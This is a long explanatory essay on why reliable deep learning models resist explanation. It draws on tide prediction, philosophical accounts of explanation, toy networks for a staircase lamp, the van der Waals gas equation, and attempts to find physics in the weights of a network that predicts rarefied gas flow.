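# Why deep learning models resist explanation even when their predictions are reliable

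## Prediction, explanation and understanding

Deep learning is a method of building predictive models in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. The resulting models, called deep neural networks, forecast weather, predict the shapes of proteins and classify medical scans, often very accurately. A scientist who uses one may still be unable to explain why the phenomenon behaves as it does, or how the network reached its answer. Philosophers use the word *opacity* for a lack of knowledge that people can use about how a model reaches its outputs or what it has learned. People could predict things they could not explain long before there were computers.

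People could predict tides, for example, without knowing what moved the water. John of Wallingford, an English monk who died in 1245, collected a manuscript with a table for the "flood at London Bridge". *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) gives the rule behind it: high water comes 3 hours 48 minutes after the Moon crosses the meridian at new and full moon, and 48 minutes later on each following day. At new moon the crossing falls at about noon, so the rule puts the afternoon tide at 3.48, and five days later at 7.48. Henry Philips later added a correction that rose and fell over 15 days, and John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, used measurements from the Thames to compute London tide times for 1683 to 1688. The theories of the time were little help to either of them. Galileo's gave one tide a day, although sailors saw two, and the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher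 attributed the tides to "nitrous effluvia" from the Moon.

Isaac Newton explained in 1687 why the sea rises twice a day. Tide and Time's *The importance of tides* gives a simplified version of his explanation, in which the Moon's gravity pulls the sea into a bulge on the near side of the Earth. The Earth also swings around the centre of mass it shares with the Moon, and the centrifugal effect of that motion raises a matching bulge on the far side. As the Earth turns, it carries each coast through both bulges, which produces two high tides a day. But this account leaves out the land and the resonance of individual ocean basins, so nobody could work out the hour of high water at London Bridge from it alone. According to NOAA's *History of Tidal Analysis and Prediction*, tide-table makers in 1884 still worked from tables and curves they had constructed from observations at each port.

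### What makes an answer an explanation

A set of claims can be true and well supported but explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which describes what a species looks like but not why it looks that way.

Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account holds that explaining an event means deducing it from at least one law of nature and the facts of the case. An astronomer can deduce where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of the Sun and Mars, and the planet's present position and velocity. When Mars arrives, the same deduction explains why it is there. The deduction shows that the event was to be expected, so explaining and predicting are very nearly the same activity on this account.

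A valid deduction can predict a fact without explaining it. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone who knows that light travels in straight lines can deduce either length from the other. The pole's height explains the shadow's length but not the reverse, even though measuring the shadow is an excellent way to find the pole's height. Wesley Salmon added a case of irrelevance: all men who take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them, so he fails to become pregnant. The argument is valid, but the pills are irrelevant to the outcome. A neural network can likewise predict very well from an effect of the outcome, or from a feature that accompanies the outcome but makes no difference to it.

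Salmon concluded that an explanation has to trace the causal processes and interactions that lead up to an event. Later philosophers, the "new mechanists", held that it should describe the organised parts that produce the event. Their standard example is the nerve impulse, which physiologists explain by describing the channels in the cell membrane, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing its mechanism. Carl Craver holds that a description of a mechanism needs all the relevant detail, while other philosophers argue that leaving some out can improve an explanation.

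James Woodward proposed a test that does not depend on settling that dispute. An explanation of why something happened must also let us work out what would have happened under different conditions. For example, the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire has strength λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Coulomb's law explains this formula because a physicist can use the law to derive both the formula and the field that would result if the wire were bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation because changing it would not affect the field.

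The explanation of the tides passes the same test. Daniel Bernoulli used Newton's theory and French observations to estimate that the lunar tide was about 2.5 times the size of the solar one. Without the Moon, there would still be tides, about two-fifths the size of the lunar ones, and their timing would follow the Sun. The London Bridge rule gives no prediction for a moonless Earth, because its only input is the Moon's crossing.

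A generalization can also pass Woodward's test to a greater or lesser degree. Hooke's law, on which a spring's restoring force grows in proportion to its extension, holds until someone stretches the spring too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of masses and distances, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become large. A neural network returns a number for almost any input, including inputs describing situations nobody has observed, so users can mistake its output for the answer to a what-if question. The output is a correct answer only if the world would respond to the change in that way.

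Understanding is a person's grasp of an explanation, which shows when they use it to answer new questions. Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, reviews an argument by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that complexity damages understanding but leaves explanation intact. A deduction with a million steps still satisfies Hempel's conditions for explanation, even though nobody can follow it. By one common criterion, a scientist finds a theory intelligible when she can see its qualitative consequences without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who has grasped Newton's account of the tides sees immediately that they should be larger when the Moon is nearer.

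### How a network learns

An *analytic model*, such as Newton's theory of the tides, consists of equations that someone derived from stated assumptions. A *learned model* gets its behaviour mainly from fitting many parameters to data. In a deep network, most of these parameters are *weights*, the multipliers on the connections between layered units called "neurons". Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on.

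A very small network shows all the parts. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when exactly one of them is up. Write x₁ and x₂ for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. Two units in a middle layer and one output unit are enough:

- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = a − 2b

| Switches (x₁, x₂) | a | b | Output | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
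| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | off |

The weights are the four 1s on the switches, the 1 on a and the −2 on b. The "max" turns negative sums into zero, which makes the network more than a weighted sum. No weighted sum of the two switches could reproduce the lamp.

The weights of a real network are set by an algorithm rather than by hand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers fix the architecture (the number of units and how they connect), give the weights initial values, and choose a *loss*, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers. The algorithm then changes the weights to reduce the loss. Suppose the last weight in the lamp network is −1 instead of −2. With both switches up, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, where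 it should be 0, and the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to the faulty weight is 2. *Gradient descent* moves the weight in the direction opposite to the slope, by a small fraction of the slope. If the fraction is a tenth, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2, the output falls to 0.8 and the error falls to 0.64. More steps bring the weight close to −2. In real training, the algorithm adjusts all the weights together, over many examples.

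Researchers then try the network on a *test set*, examples they kept out of training. If it does badly they change the set-up and train again. The test score is evidence of *reliability*, meaning how often a model's outputs are right over a stated range of conditions, and the stated range matters a good deal. Here is another network for the same lamp:

- c = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- d = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output = c + d

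This difference network is also right in all four cases. But if the switches are replaced with sliders and both are set to one half, the counting network above gives 1 and the difference network gives 0, and nothing in the data favours either answer. This is a small case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. Captain Cook met such a shift in Queensland. He relied on European mariners' way of describing tides with two numbers, which suited the regular twice-daily pattern at home, but successive high tides in Queensland differ markedly in height. Woodworth connects this inequality with the near sinking of the *Endeavour* in June 1770.

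A good test score therefore doesn't show why a model predicts well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three possibilities: the model has learned a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of the training data. Testing on data from the same source as the training data may not distinguish between them.

The starting weights determine which of the two lamp networks training produces. Both networks have zero loss, so gradient descent that starts at either set of weights stays there. A program usually generates the starting weights randomly from a number called the *seed*. These weights are an example of a *model ingredient*, which is anything that a result may depend on and that could have been different. Other ingredients include physical assumptions, terms in an equation, the architecture and the training data. Changing an ingredient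 and seeing what happens to the result applies Woodward's test to the model instead of the world.

### What can stay unknown when every weight is in view

Every part of the lamp networks can be inspected, and in principle the same is true of a network of any size. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, which is not true of the material objects that physicists study, yet theorists still have little success in predicting how networks will behave. Much of this difficulty comes from size. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, report that models typically have millions of weights and that the largest have trillions. They add that, outside neuroscience, these models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, so a reader cannot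 search the weights for the one that stands for temperature.

Some programs are opaque only because outsiders cannot inspect them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, which is a black box because it is proprietary. Its owner could remove this opacity by publishing the program. Publication would not help if a computation had more steps than anyone could follow. Paul Humphreys had this difficulty in mind when he introduced the idea of epistemic opacity into the philosophy of computer simulation. Someone who has all of a deep network's weights may still not know at least three separate things about it.

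One difficulty is understanding how training arrived at a model's weights, which Stein and Raidl call *learning opacity*. An engineer can record every update and still not understand why training went the way it did, because small differences in the starting weights can grow, the process feeds back on itself, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. These are basic features of how networks learn, and Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

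A person may also not know what procedure the weights carry out. The counting network counts the switches that are up and subtracts two if both are up, a short description that can be found with a few lines of algebra. A large network also has a formula, but usually nobody has a description of it short enough to use.

A complete account of the procedure can still leave open how the procedure relates to the phenomenon, as the lamp shows. Inside the wall, two wires run between the switches, each switch connects to one of them, and the lamp lights when both switches connect to the same wire. Neither counting nor taking differences describes this wiring. Humphreys uses the term *representational opacity* for being unable to tell how a network represents its subject. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) contrasts this with the case in which most elements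 of a model each stand for some element of the phenomenon.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Researchers often study a trained network through *post-hoc explanations*, accounts of its behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the output. They want these explanations to be *faithful*, that is, to describe correctly what the network computes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable network need not explain the phenomenon, even when both the faithfulness and the reliability are perfect. Reliability is checked by comparing the network's outputs with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither comparison involves how the phenomenon works.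 The counting network is perfectly reliable over the four switch positions, and the description of its procedure is perfectly faithful, but an electrician would learn nothing from either about the wiring.

Over those four positions, the lamp network gives the right answer to "what if someone had flipped the top switch?", so it may seem to explain something by Woodward's standard. But we can read its output that way only because we know that flipping a switch changes the lamp, and we learned that from handling switches, not from the weights. The network also gives no answer about cutting a wire. Oh and Jin say that the missing support has to come from outside, through independent theory, systems whose structure is already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. With that support, a faithful explanation can at least provide a hypothesis worth testing. Emily Sullivan, who is more hopeful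 about what scientists can learn from networks, also looks for this support in evidence that links the model to its target.

Trusting a prediction requires less than explaining it. People relied on microscopes without knowing how the instruments worked, and Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can likewise establish that an opaque network is reliable over a specified range of conditions, so long as other methods provide independent checks. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable computation. In their view, the signs of reliability include validation tests, a record of past successes and expert knowledge. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado think more is needed, including a grounding in established theory.

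The reliabilist view seems right about prediction, but it does not establish where a model stops being reliable, as Buijsman and Durán acknowledge. They describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and scored well on its test set. Although climate models are used to study warmer climates, the network failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, which was outside its training data.

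## A gas law and its visible assumptions

Users of the climate network could not tell from its weights where it would fail. The limits of an analytic model are often easier to find, because its assumptions appear as terms in an equation and a physicist can remove them one at a time. For example, the equation that the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals published in 1873 relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature, and adds only two corrections to the simplest gas law.

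### From point molecules to real ones

For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules), the ideal gas law is

p = RT/V

where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and R a constant, 0.08206 if the units are atmospheres, litres and kelvins. The law follows from treating the molecules as points that fly about without affecting one another. Their impacts on the walls produce the pressure, which rises with temperature because hotter molecules move faster. Van der Waals (1910), in *The equation of state for gases and liquids*, his Nobel lecture, recalled reading Rudolf Clausius's version of this derivation. It occurred to him that the same moving particles must still be there at the highest compression, and even in a liquid.

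Leo Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes the two corrections that van der Waals made. The first replaces V with V − b, because molecules take up room and leave each other less than the whole volume to move in. In a dilute gas, b is four times the total volume of the molecules, because the centres of two spheres cannot come closer than one diameter. Each pair therefore rules out a sphere with eight times the volume of one molecule, or four molecular volumes per molecule.

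The second correction is for attraction. Neighbours pull a molecule in the middle of the gas equally in all directions, but a molecule about to hit the wall has neighbours only behind it. They slow it down, and it hits the wall less hard. The number of molecules near the wall is proportional to the density, and so is the pull on each of them, so the loss of pressure is proportional to the density squared. For one mole it is a/V², where a measures the strength of the attraction. The result is

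p = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

Van der Waals derived the second term by treating the space as if matter of average density filled it continuously, although at any moment a given point may hold a molecule or nothing. This is an *idealisation*, a deliberate falsehood that makes a model tractable or isolates what matters. Kadanoff calls the result a mean-field equation, meaning that an average replaces the fluctuating influence of a particle's neighbours.

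### Taking the assumptions out

For carbon dioxide, a is 3.592 L² atm/mol² and b is 0.0427 L/mol. Suppose one mole of it fills a one-litre vessel at 300 K. Then RT is 24.62, V − b is 0.9573 and a/V² is 3.59, which gives four possible pressures:

| Assumptions | Formula | Pressure (atm) |
|---|---|---|
| No size, no attraction | RT/V | 24.6 |
| Size only | RT/(V − b) | 25.7 |
| Attraction only | RT/V − a/V² | 21.0 |
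| Size and attraction | RT/(V − b) − a/V² | 22.1 |

The measured pressure of carbon dioxide at this density and temperature is about 21.7 atm. The full equation's prediction is about 2 per cent too high, and the ideal law's is about 13 per cent too high.

The two middle rows show the pressure with one effect removed. It would be 25.7 atm if the molecules did not attract one another, and 21.0 atm if they attracted one another but took up no room. Attraction lowers the pressure about three times as much as size raises it, which is why carbon dioxide falls below the ideal value. Nobody can switch off the attraction between its molecules to check this, but helium is a rough substitute because its constant *a* is about a hundred times smaller. Helium's pressure under the same conditions is slightly above the ideal value, as we would expect from the "size only" row.

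Anyone with the full equation can also work out how dilute a gas must be before the ideal law is good enough, without testing the law on every gas. In a ten-litre vessel, for example, the ideal law and the full equation differ by only about 1 per cent.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, rate the van der Waals equation as more explanatory than the ideal gas law because it holds under a wider range of changes. In their view, the most basic way to deepen an explanation is to include in the equation a factor that the earlier one treated as a background condition. Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also give the time of a fall on Mars. Van der Waals likewise added the size of molecules and the attraction between them.

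### Tracing the failures

Below about 304 K, carbon dioxide can exist as a liquid and a vapour side by side. As the temperature rises, their densities approach each other, and at the *critical point* the difference disappears. There, the van der Waals curve of pressure against volume has neither slope nor curvature, and those two conditions give

V = 3b, T = 8a/(27Rb), p = a/(27b²)

When these values go into the ratio pV/RT, a and b cancel and leave 3/8, or 0.375, for every substance. The chemist Sydney Young measured 1/3.77, or about 0.27.

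Van der Waals attributed the difference to b. He had never expected constant values of a and b to match experiment, and was astonished that people thought he had. As a gas becomes denser, b gets smaller, and van der Waals calculated from Thomas Andrews's measurements on carbon dioxide that it fell by about a third. If b varies in this way, the critical volume is about 2.12 times the dilute value of b instead of 3 times, while the critical pressure and temperature don't change. The ratio becomes 0.375 × 2.12/3, or 0.265, in agreement with Young. But van der Waals never found the law by which b decreases, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

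Another discrepancy was harder to remove. If a is constant and b depends only on volume, a certain combination of the measured properties of a liquid and its vapour should be the same at every temperature. In Young's data, it rose by about 10 per cent as the temperature fell to 1 per cent below the critical temperature, and by 40 per cent at two-thirds of the critical temperature. Van der Waals could not reproduce this abrupt rise by letting a or b vary with temperature, unless he gave them impossible values above the critical point. He concluded that molecules must gather into clusters. Ludwig Boltzmann had once told him that he could not reduce molecular attraction to a smooth inward force, and van der Waals now thought he understood why. The attraction is appreciable only at distances close to the size of a molecule, so it depends on the few molecules nearby, which an average over the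 whole gas does not capture.

The averaging also makes the equation wrong about how the two densities approach each other. Just below the critical temperature T_c, their difference is proportional to (1 − T/T_c)^β, where β is called a critical exponent. The van der Waals equation gives β = 1/2. In *Theories of Matter* (2010), Kadanoff compares this with E. A. Guggenheim's data on simple fluids, which give about 1/3. If the temperature moves a hundred times closer to the critical value, the equation makes the density difference ten times smaller, but in a real fluid it shrinks only about 4.6 times. Near the critical point the density fluctuates over long distances, so an average poorly describes what any one molecule encounters. Letting b vary smoothly doesn't correct the exponent, because every mean-field theory of this kind gives 1/2.

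Physicists could identify the faulty assumption without knowing what should replace it. They found a general replacement only in the 1970s, about a century after van der Waals's thesis.

### Results that do not depend on the molecules

The replacement was the *renormalisation group*, a method for working out how the description of a system changes with scale. A physicist averages over small blocks, works out how the blocks interact, and repeats the procedure with larger blocks. Near the critical point the fluctuations are far larger than a molecule, so the procedure takes many steps, and most of the molecular detail matters less at each one. According to *Theories of Matter*, what remains depends mainly on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that distinguishes the two phases. Carbon dioxide and a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down share both features,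 so they have the same exponent, about 0.33, although their parts have little in common.

This agreement between different materials is called *universality*. Van der Waals's equation already implied agreement of another kind. If pressure, volume and temperature are all expressed as multiples of their critical values, written with a subscript r, then a and b drop out:

p_r = 8T_r/(3V_r − 1) − 3/V_r²

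Every fluid should then follow the same curve, and physicists used this idea to estimate the conditions under which hydrogen would liquefy before anyone had liquefied it. Real fluids follow the curve only approximately. Universality in the modern sense applies only near the critical point, but there it also includes magnets.

Universality explains the exponent by showing that it does not depend on molecular detail. This explanation still passes Woodward's test. Replacing carbon dioxide with xenon leaves the exponent at about 0.33, whereas in the corresponding two-dimensional system it is 1/8. A calculation that included every force between carbon dioxide molecules might also give 0.33, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that those particular forces were responsible.

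This is also why physicists learn so much from very crude models. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down, and Kadanoff holds that adding detail would not make it any better for finding a magnet's general features. The biologist Richard Levins similarly proposed that a result is more credible if it holds in several models with different simplifications. Philosophers disagree about how crude models explain. Duede (2023) reports in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think such a model explains because it belongs to the same universality class as the real system, and that resemblance plays no part. Marc Lange replies that belonging to the same class is a resemblance.

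### A network fitted to the same pressures

A deep network trained on thousands of measured pressures of carbon dioxide, with volume and temperature as inputs, could easily be more accurate than the van der Waals equation, which is off by 0.4 atm at one litre. Hitchcock and Woodward note that a shallow rule can be more accurate within its own domain than a deeper theory. But the network has no part that someone could remove to find the pressure of a gas without attraction. Setting a weight to zero would change the output, but not to the pressure of any such gas.

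A single weight does not need a particular value. In the counting network for the staircase lamp, the first unit gives each switch a weight of 1, and its result also has a weight of 1 in the output. Doubling the two incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves every output the same. In the van der Waals equation, by contrast, doubling the constant a changes the pressure, and no new value of b can make up for that at every volume.

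In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call a model "elementwise representational" if each of its parts stands for something in the phenomenon. They illustrate this with the marks of Portuguese school pupils, on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model predicts the mathematics mark as 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is the pupil's Portuguese mark minus the average. A pupil who is average in Portuguese has a predicted mathematics mark of 10.46, and each extra mark in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). A three-layer network reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, although the comparison is somewhat uneven because the network used all the recorded attributes of the pupils and the linear model used only one. But a high weight in the network might raise the prediction, lower it or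 make no difference, depending on the rest of the network.

The gas network still has assumptions, but they are in its architecture, data and training:

- If its units use the "max" function of the lamp networks, its predictions consist of straight pieces. Far enough beyond the measured volumes, the predicted pressure continues in a straight line, while the real pressure levels off towards zero.
- If all the data come from above 304 K, the network has no examples of the gas turning into a liquid.
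- If the loss is the squared error in atmospheres, high pressures count for most, and the network may do badly on dilute gas.

Choices like these give a learning method its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. A researcher can change any of these choices and retrain the network, but that tests the network rather than the behavior of the gas. Luigi Scorzato argues that the complexity of a model's assumptions affects how much people should rely on it.

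### Whether weights can have meaning

The philosopher Florian Boge argues that the weights of a network have no content. When the equation for a damped oscillation describes a mass on a spring, one symbol stands for the position of the mass and another is related to friction. When it describes a chemical whose concentration rises and falls, the symbols take on new meanings. When someone uses a network for a new subject, only the inputs and outputs take on new meanings. The weights had no meaning before, and the network predicts equally well without it. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, takes this to mean that scientists cannot reason from the parts of a network to the parts of its subject. Boge concludes that the network does not explain anything by itself.

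The van der Waals equation makes the unrealistic assumption that the attraction between molecules is spread evenly through space. Because this assumption describes a physical feature of the gas, even if wrongly, a physicist can ask how wrong it is and try to correct it. Boge's complaint about neural networks is not that they, too, are unrealistic.

Training sometimes produces parts of a network that do seem to stand for something. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt describe a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the positions of a simulated pendulum. All the information had to pass through a middle layer with only a few units. Those units came to hold the two constants in the pendulum's equation, which nobody had given to the network. Boge thinks that networks only emulate acquiring concepts. In any case, Iten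 and colleagues could recognise the constants because they already knew the equation. A similar network trained on many gases might hold two numbers for each gas, but they could just as well be a/b and b as a and b.

Duede argues that trained networks represent their targets, because their inputs and outputs stand for measured quantities. But Duede finds no good evidence that individual units or layers stand for separate aspects of the target, and so compares networks to highly idealised models. One example is the lattice gas, which simulates a flowing fluid with points on a grid. The model can reproduce the large-scale flow even though nobody thinks the fluid contains a grid.

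Emily Sullivan also compares networks to highly idealised models. On the view of representation she draws on, a model represents its target if people have a way of translating facts about the model into true claims about the target. A photographic negative represents a face in this sense, because a viewer who knows to reverse the tones can learn from it what the face looks like. For the gas network, such a translation exists. At low density the van der Waals equation is approximately

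pV/RT = 1 + (b − a/RT)/V

so a physicist could ask the network for the pressure of dilute gas at two temperatures and solve for a and b. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend questioning the whole model in this general way instead of searching through its parts, though they warn that without further assumptions the answers reveal associations and not causes. And only someone who already had van der Waals's theory would know that the two numbers measured size and attraction.

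Some philosophers hold that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, think that a version of this argument applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins, and that such systems may accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. This conclusion may be modest, judging by the ideal gas law. The law is accurate to about 1 per cent in the ten-litre vessel, although it treats molecules as having no size. Its success there is evidence that size makes little difference in a dilute gas, but not that molecules are points.

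Kieval worries that the idea of representation becomes trivial if it covers any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another. People who use a standard network only read off its predictions. Kieval thinks that a network can represent its subject indirectly if researchers build relevant theory into the architecture. For instance, they could design the gas network to output only a correction to the ideal gas law that shrinks to zero as the volume grows. The individual weights would still mean nothing, but researchers would have a reason to trust the network on gas more dilute than any in its data.

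Physicists also rely on fitted numbers and opaque computations, so the difference between their models and neural networks may be one of degree. *Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, points out that physicists use data to fix the free parameters of the Standard Model of particle physics, such as the mass of the Higgs boson. They also treat simulations of the climate or of young stars rather like black boxes, running them under many conditions and looking for patterns. Van der Waals, too, calculated a and b from measurements at the critical point.

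The derivation established what b stood for before anyone measured it. Dividing its value, 0.0427 L, by four and then by the number of molecules in a mole gives the volume of one molecule. The molecule's diameter is then about 0.32 nanometres, which researchers can check with other kinds of experiment. The blog describes a similar advantage of the Standard Model, whose particles and fields also apply to atoms, stars and nuclear reactors. By contrast, people usually generalise a language model by asking it for more predictions.

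Equations can lose this advantage as people adjust them to fit data. In 1949 Otto Redlich and Joseph Kwong changed the attraction term in van der Waals's equation. Their version gives 21.8 atm for the mole of carbon dioxide in one litre, which is closer to the measured value than van der Waals's 22.1. But its b is about 0.030 L/mol instead of 0.043, so the same calculation would give molecules 30 per cent smaller in volume. The most accurate modern equations for carbon dioxide are much like a network that corrects the ideal law, because they have dozens of fitted coefficients, most of which don't correspond to any property of a molecule.

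## Rarefied gas and modular addition, two searches for a method in the weights

In *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, the physicists Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) looked for physical meaning in the weights of a network that predicts how very thin nitrogen flows past an array of tiny cylinders. They found no trace of the equations that govern the gas, and asked whether science may have to do without insight once its problems become complex enough, a prospect the mathematician Steven Strogatz had already called the "end of insight". Researchers have had more success with a small network that does modular addition. They recovered much of its method from the weights and tested their account of it by removing parts of the network.

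### A network for thin gas

Van der Waals's equation describes a gas at rest. To calculate how a gas flows, engineers usually treat it as a continuous fluid, which works if molecules collide with one another far more often than with the walls. In an air filter, a molecule may travel the width of a fibre before hitting another molecule. The *Knudsen number* is the average distance between collisions divided by the size of the obstacle, here the diameter of a cylinder. When it exceeds about 0.1, treating the gas as a continuous fluid is no longer accurate enough.

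Physicists then use the Boltzmann equation. In one dimension, and without outside forces, it is

∂f/∂t + v ∂f/∂x = Q(f, f)

where f is the density of molecules that are at position x and have velocity v at time t. The left side describes molecules moving freely, each at its own velocity. Q is the effect of collisions, which knock some molecules out of a given velocity and others into it. It contains f twice because a collision takes two molecules. As with van der Waals's a and b, a physicist can remove a term and know what the result means: without Q, the equation describes molecules that never collide.

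The equation has exact solutions for only a few simple shapes, so Tucny, Lauricella and colleagues (2025) simulated their training data in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for microflows*. Their program followed 6.6 million sample particles as they moved and collided at random, and simulating each flow took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. They trained the network on nine flows, with Knudsen numbers from 0.1 to 3.

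The network receives two coordinates and a Knudsen number. It returns the velocity of the gas in two directions, the pressure and three components of stress at that point. An initial layer makes the flow repeat from one cylinder to the next, and nine hidden layers of 100 units follow. The network is "physics-informed", meaning that its loss penalizes outputs that violate the conservation of mass or momentum.

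Training took less than two hours, and the network predicts a flow in under two seconds. It did well on a flow the team had kept out of training, with a Knudsen number of 0.7. At a Knudsen number of 5, beyond the training range, it got the pattern right but overshot by up to about 20 per cent in places. Tucny, Lauricella and colleagues point out that the conservation equations do not contain the Knudsen number. The penalty keeps each flow physically coherent but gives no information about how the flow should change as the gas gets thinner.

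### The pattern the physicists hoped to find

The hope of finding physics in the weights came from an analogy in *A note on the physical interpretation of neural PDE's* (Succi, 2025), which compared a signal passing through a network's layers to a physical quantity changing over time, with one layer per time step. The weights between two layers would then describe how information spreads during that step.

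Heat in a metal rod shows what such weights could look like. Divide the rod into five cells, and suppose that at each step a cell's new temperature is half its old temperature plus a quarter of each neighbour's. (The surroundings beyond both ends stay at zero.) A program can store this rule as a table of weights:

| New temperature | Old, cell 1 | Old, cell 2 | Old, cell 3 | Old, cell 4 | Old, cell 5 |
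|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | ½ | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ½ |

All the non-zero weights lie in a band along the diagonal, so someone who knew nothing about heat could see that each cell affects only itself and its neighbours. For a gas on a two-dimensional grid, the band would be made of blocks, and Tucny, Durve and Succi thought at least a rough version of it might appear in their network.

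But when they plotted how often each value occurred among a layer's weights, they got roughly a bell curve centred on zero, as random numbers could have given. The journal version, *Is the end of insight in sight?* (Tucny, Durve and Succi, October 2025), also reports the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is zero for an exact bell curve and was between −0.65 and −0.5 for the network. The physicists accept that this difference from a bell curve is real but see no physical structure in it.

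They conclude that simulation and deep learning can reach the same predictions in fundamentally different ways. In their preprint, they ask whether, beyond some level of complexity, insight might become "a luxury we can no longer afford". In the journal version, they take a milder position, describing explainability as an aspiration that depends on the field and adding that machine learning is not unscientific just because its weights have no readable structure.

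### What a histogram can miss

Tucny, Durve and Succi raised some of the objections to their test themselves. The analogy requires the units of a layer to have an order, like the cells of the rod, but in most networks the units have no order. They thought an order was more plausible in their case because the inputs are positions in space. They also acknowledged that rescaling the data and penalising large weights blurred any link between the weights and the physics.

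Other objections come from general reasoning about networks, not from a published reply. One is that a histogram shows how many weights have each value but not where they are. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, and a band like the rod's has room for 298. Moving the 298 weights largest in magnitude into the band would make it obvious but leave the histogram unchanged. The histogram does rule out a strict band, because about 97 per cent of the weights would then be zero and the plot would have a tall spike in the middle.

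Looking at the whole matrix might not be enough either, because the order of the units is arbitrary. In the counting network for the staircase lamp, we can list either of the two middle units first, as long as each keeps its own weights. A layer of 100 units can be listed in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders without changing what the network computes. Shuffling the cells in the rod's table would scatter the band, although the rod would conduct heat as before. Anyone looking for a band in a trained network would first have to find an order that reveals it.

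It is also doubtful that the gas network should have a band in any order. Each row of the rod's table belongs to a place on the rod, but the gas network handles one point at a time and uses the same 100 units for every point, while the simulation's grid had 65,536 cells. The loss also doesn't contain the Boltzmann equation, which affects training only through the simulated data.

The bell curve may have been there before training. Tucny, Lauricella and colleagues drew the starting weights at random with the standard "Glorot normal" recipe. In TensorFlow, the software they used, this recipe usually draws from a bell curve cut off at two standard deviations. Such a curve has an excess kurtosis of about −0.63, which is within the range found in the trained network. Comparing the final weights with the starting ones would show how much of the shape came from training.

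The preprint, but not the journal version, argues that combining the layers would probably not reveal any order, because the product of random-looking matrices is still effectively random. But matrices can look random in a histogram and still be closely related. For example, if we randomly rotate a 100-dimensional space, the entries of the rotation matrix closely follow a bell curve, and so do those of the matrix that reverses the rotation. Yet the product of these two matrices has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

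In a later study, *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi (2026) trained a network ten times on Burgers' equation, which describes a wave that steepens while viscosity smooths it out, and changed only the random starting weights. All ten networks reached essentially the same loss and agreed well with a standard numerical solution, but their weights were largely uncorrelated. This is good evidence that no single weight has a fixed physical meaning, but weaker evidence that the networks used different methods. Ganguly and colleagues compared the weights position by position, so two copies of one network with their units in different orders would also have looked unrelated.

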